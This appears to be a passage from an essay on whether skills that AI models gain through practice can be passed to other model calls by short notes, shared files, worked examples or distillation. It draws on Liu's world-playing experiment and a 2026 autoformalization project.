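Some researchers expect messages and shared stores to be enough. They think practice is useful because it leads people to lemmas, methods and warnings, all of which they can write down for others. Liu's experiment supports this, since models that had never played a world did almost perfectly after reading 300 characters of the designer's notes. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) applies the idea to a whole project. Its agents keep files of general techniques and conventions for translating mathematics into Lean, and its researchers expect these files to help in other projects.

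The opposing view is that some concepts require practice that no short message can replace, as Yudkowsky argued about Hessian-free optimization. The small Form specialist is some evidence for this, because it learned from thousands of examples a skill that much larger models did not get from a short guide. Liu's results are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because Liu designed the worlds' rules to fit into a short note and kept a world only if a model with that note succeeded in at least eight of ten lives. A world that required practice would have failed this check. Several designer's notes stated every rule but worked only after rewording.

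The disagreement is partly about how long a message can be. Worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base-9 addition, so a prompt with enough room can supply some practice. One branch of a tree could solve many problems with a new concept and send the best solutions to the other branches. If including those solutions in every call takes too many tokens, distillation could put the practice into the weights.

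The ability to recognise when a concept applies is harder to pass on. A call may receive a question about numbers of the form (a − 1)(b − 1) + 1 that never uses the word "star-prime". The lemma may be in a shared file, but the call will look there only if it first recognises that the lemma might be relevant. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches show how easily a model can miss something it isn't already looking for.
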